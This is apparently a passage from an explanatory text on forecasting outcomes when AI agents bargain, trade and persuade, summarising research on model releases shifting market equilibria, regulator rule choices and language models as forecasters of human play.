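A measured table also shows what happens when someone adds an agent to it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, the August revision of their "Poisoned Apple" paper, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) built tables from 80,100 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion among 13 language models. They assumed that two principals, Alice and Bob, choose models in equilibrium. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the players know each other's circumstances, to make the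 equilibrium as fair or as efficient as possible.

In the main example, Alice and Bob divide a sum of money that shrinks with delay. They can choose among four models until Alice releases a fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
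| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

Under the old rules, Alice would use the new model and the division would become less fair, so the regulator changes the rules to let each side know how much the other loses from delay. Under the new rules, neither side wants to use the new model, but Alice still ends up with 0.03 more than before its release and Bob with 0.04 less. Bob would have done worse under the old rules, getting only 0.40.

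Shapira and colleagues tested more than 50,000 such additions for each type of game and each aim of the regulator. Many additions helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. Letting the regulator ban one model made this more common. In bargaining with a regulator who wanted fairness, the share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The option to ban a model gives the regulator many more combinations of rules and bans, so the best choice is more likely to change when a new model is added. The share eventually falls if the regulator can ban enough models.

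Noise could account for some of these changes. The games are spread across 28 tables of 13 by 13 models, an average of about 17 games per cell, and the researchers solved the tables as if each cell's average payoff were exact. As in the example with A and B, a small error in one cell can create or remove an equilibrium. The models are also old, and the additions cover every possible order of release instead of the real one. The effect can therefore arise with real models' payoffs, but the percentages aren't a good estimate of how often it happens in actual markets.

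### Forecasting what people will do

Forecasts of human behaviour are still useful because people choose and instruct AI agents, and many of those agents will deal with people. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tested whether language models could forecast play in games that nobody had played before. They prompted copies of GPT-4o with descriptions of different depths of strategic reasoning, then found the mix of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in the 11–20 game.

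Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 related games. In one, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14. Each player gets their own number minus two in points, and both get 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Manning and Horton drew 1,500 of the games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each.

On average, the prompted agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts. The ratio was 1.48 against a cognitive hierarchy model (a relative of level-k reasoning), 1.38 against Nash equilibrium, and 1.22 against a uniform guess, which treats every option as equally likely. These ratios imply that the uniform guess gave people's actual choices about 13% more probability than Nash equilibrium did.

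The equilibrium did badly partly because it often gave a high probability to the wrong choice. Most of the equilibria predicted a single choice. To avoid giving every other choice zero probability, Manning and Horton assumed that people followed the forecast 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random. In a game with ten options, the predicted choice then gets a probability of 82% and each of the others gets 2%. Under this scoring method, such a forecast does better than a uniform guess only if more than about 43% of people make the predicted choice.

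Most games also had several equilibria, and one had 10,051. The researchers picked one equilibrium per game using a standard procedure that favours equilibria with higher payoffs for both players or less risk. Another procedure might have given better or worse predictions. The cognitive hierarchy model was also at a disadvantage, because its one adjustable number came from earlier studies of other games. All the games were variations on one theme, and people played them only once, so we can infer little about long negotiations from the results.

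Repeated play may require a different kind of model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with aligned versions that developers had trained further to give responses people approve of. The test covered 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, trade and two repeated games. For each decision, the researchers showed the model the game so far and recorded the probability it gave to each possible reply, such as "accept" or "reject".

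The base model's forecasts correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the aligned model's did in 22. In 2,416 one-shot games, aligned models did better, by 57 comparisons to 14. In the longer games, they also did better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 to 32, but base models did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment shifts forecasts towards what people think they should do, while repeated play involves more bluffing and retaliation.

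Nash equilibrium did fairly well in the one-shot games. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices, so it accounted for about 38% of the variation in choices from game to game. The aligned models' forecasts were also closer to the equilibrium than the base models'. But predictions can correlate highly with choices even when the predicted rates are wrong. For example, an equilibrium could predict rates of 10% and 20% in two games where the actual rates were 60% and 70%.

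In the repeated games, people played against language models, although they didn't know this for certain. That makes the results more relevant to markets where people bargain with AI agents than to markets where they bargain with one another. All the forecasting models were open-weight, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of their main models.

### When the models keep changing

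Each of these methods relies on something staying the same long enough to measure it.

| Method | What it needs | What goes wrong when models change |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the principals' payoffs | Known payoffs, and agents that pursue them | The forecast stays the same even if the new agents behave differently |
| Measured payoff table | Access to both sides' agents, and a score that reflects what principals want | Old cells describe agents that people no longer use |
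| Simulated switching between models | A measured table, and a stable set of models | New models arrive before the population settles |
| Learning from one's own results | Many similar deals, and feedback after each | Past results come from opponents that may be gone |
| Language models as forecasters of people | Human data from related games | Prompts tuned on one model may not work on the next |

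A measured table needs constant updating. If each side can choose among ten models, one new model that both can use adds 21 pairs. At 770 negotiations per pair, that is about 16,000 more negotiations. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, which would make old results wrong without any visible sign. An analyst can often rent the same model as a rival firm, but the rival's prompt is usually secret, so the table may describe an agent that the rival doesn't use.

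A firm that learns only from its own results avoids these problems but may learn too slowly. At five deals per working day, it would need 12 weeks to complete the 300 rounds that the selection rules had. By then, some of its counterparts will probably have switched models. Forecasts of people's behavior should stay accurate longer because habits change more slowly than software, but people may adjust as they get used to bargaining with AI agents.

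Regulators face the same problem. In the tables built by Shapira and colleagues, 43% to 53% of additions left the regulator's chosen rules no longer the best available.

An analyst can check whether a new model upsets a forecast without rebuilding the whole table, by running the model against each of the two agents in the predicted equilibrium. If neither principal would gain by switching to it, the old pair is still an equilibrium, though there may now be others. This check would have shown that the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro upset the forecast, because Alice gains by switching to it under the old rules. But predicting what the regulator would do next also requires new results for the other seven sets of rules.
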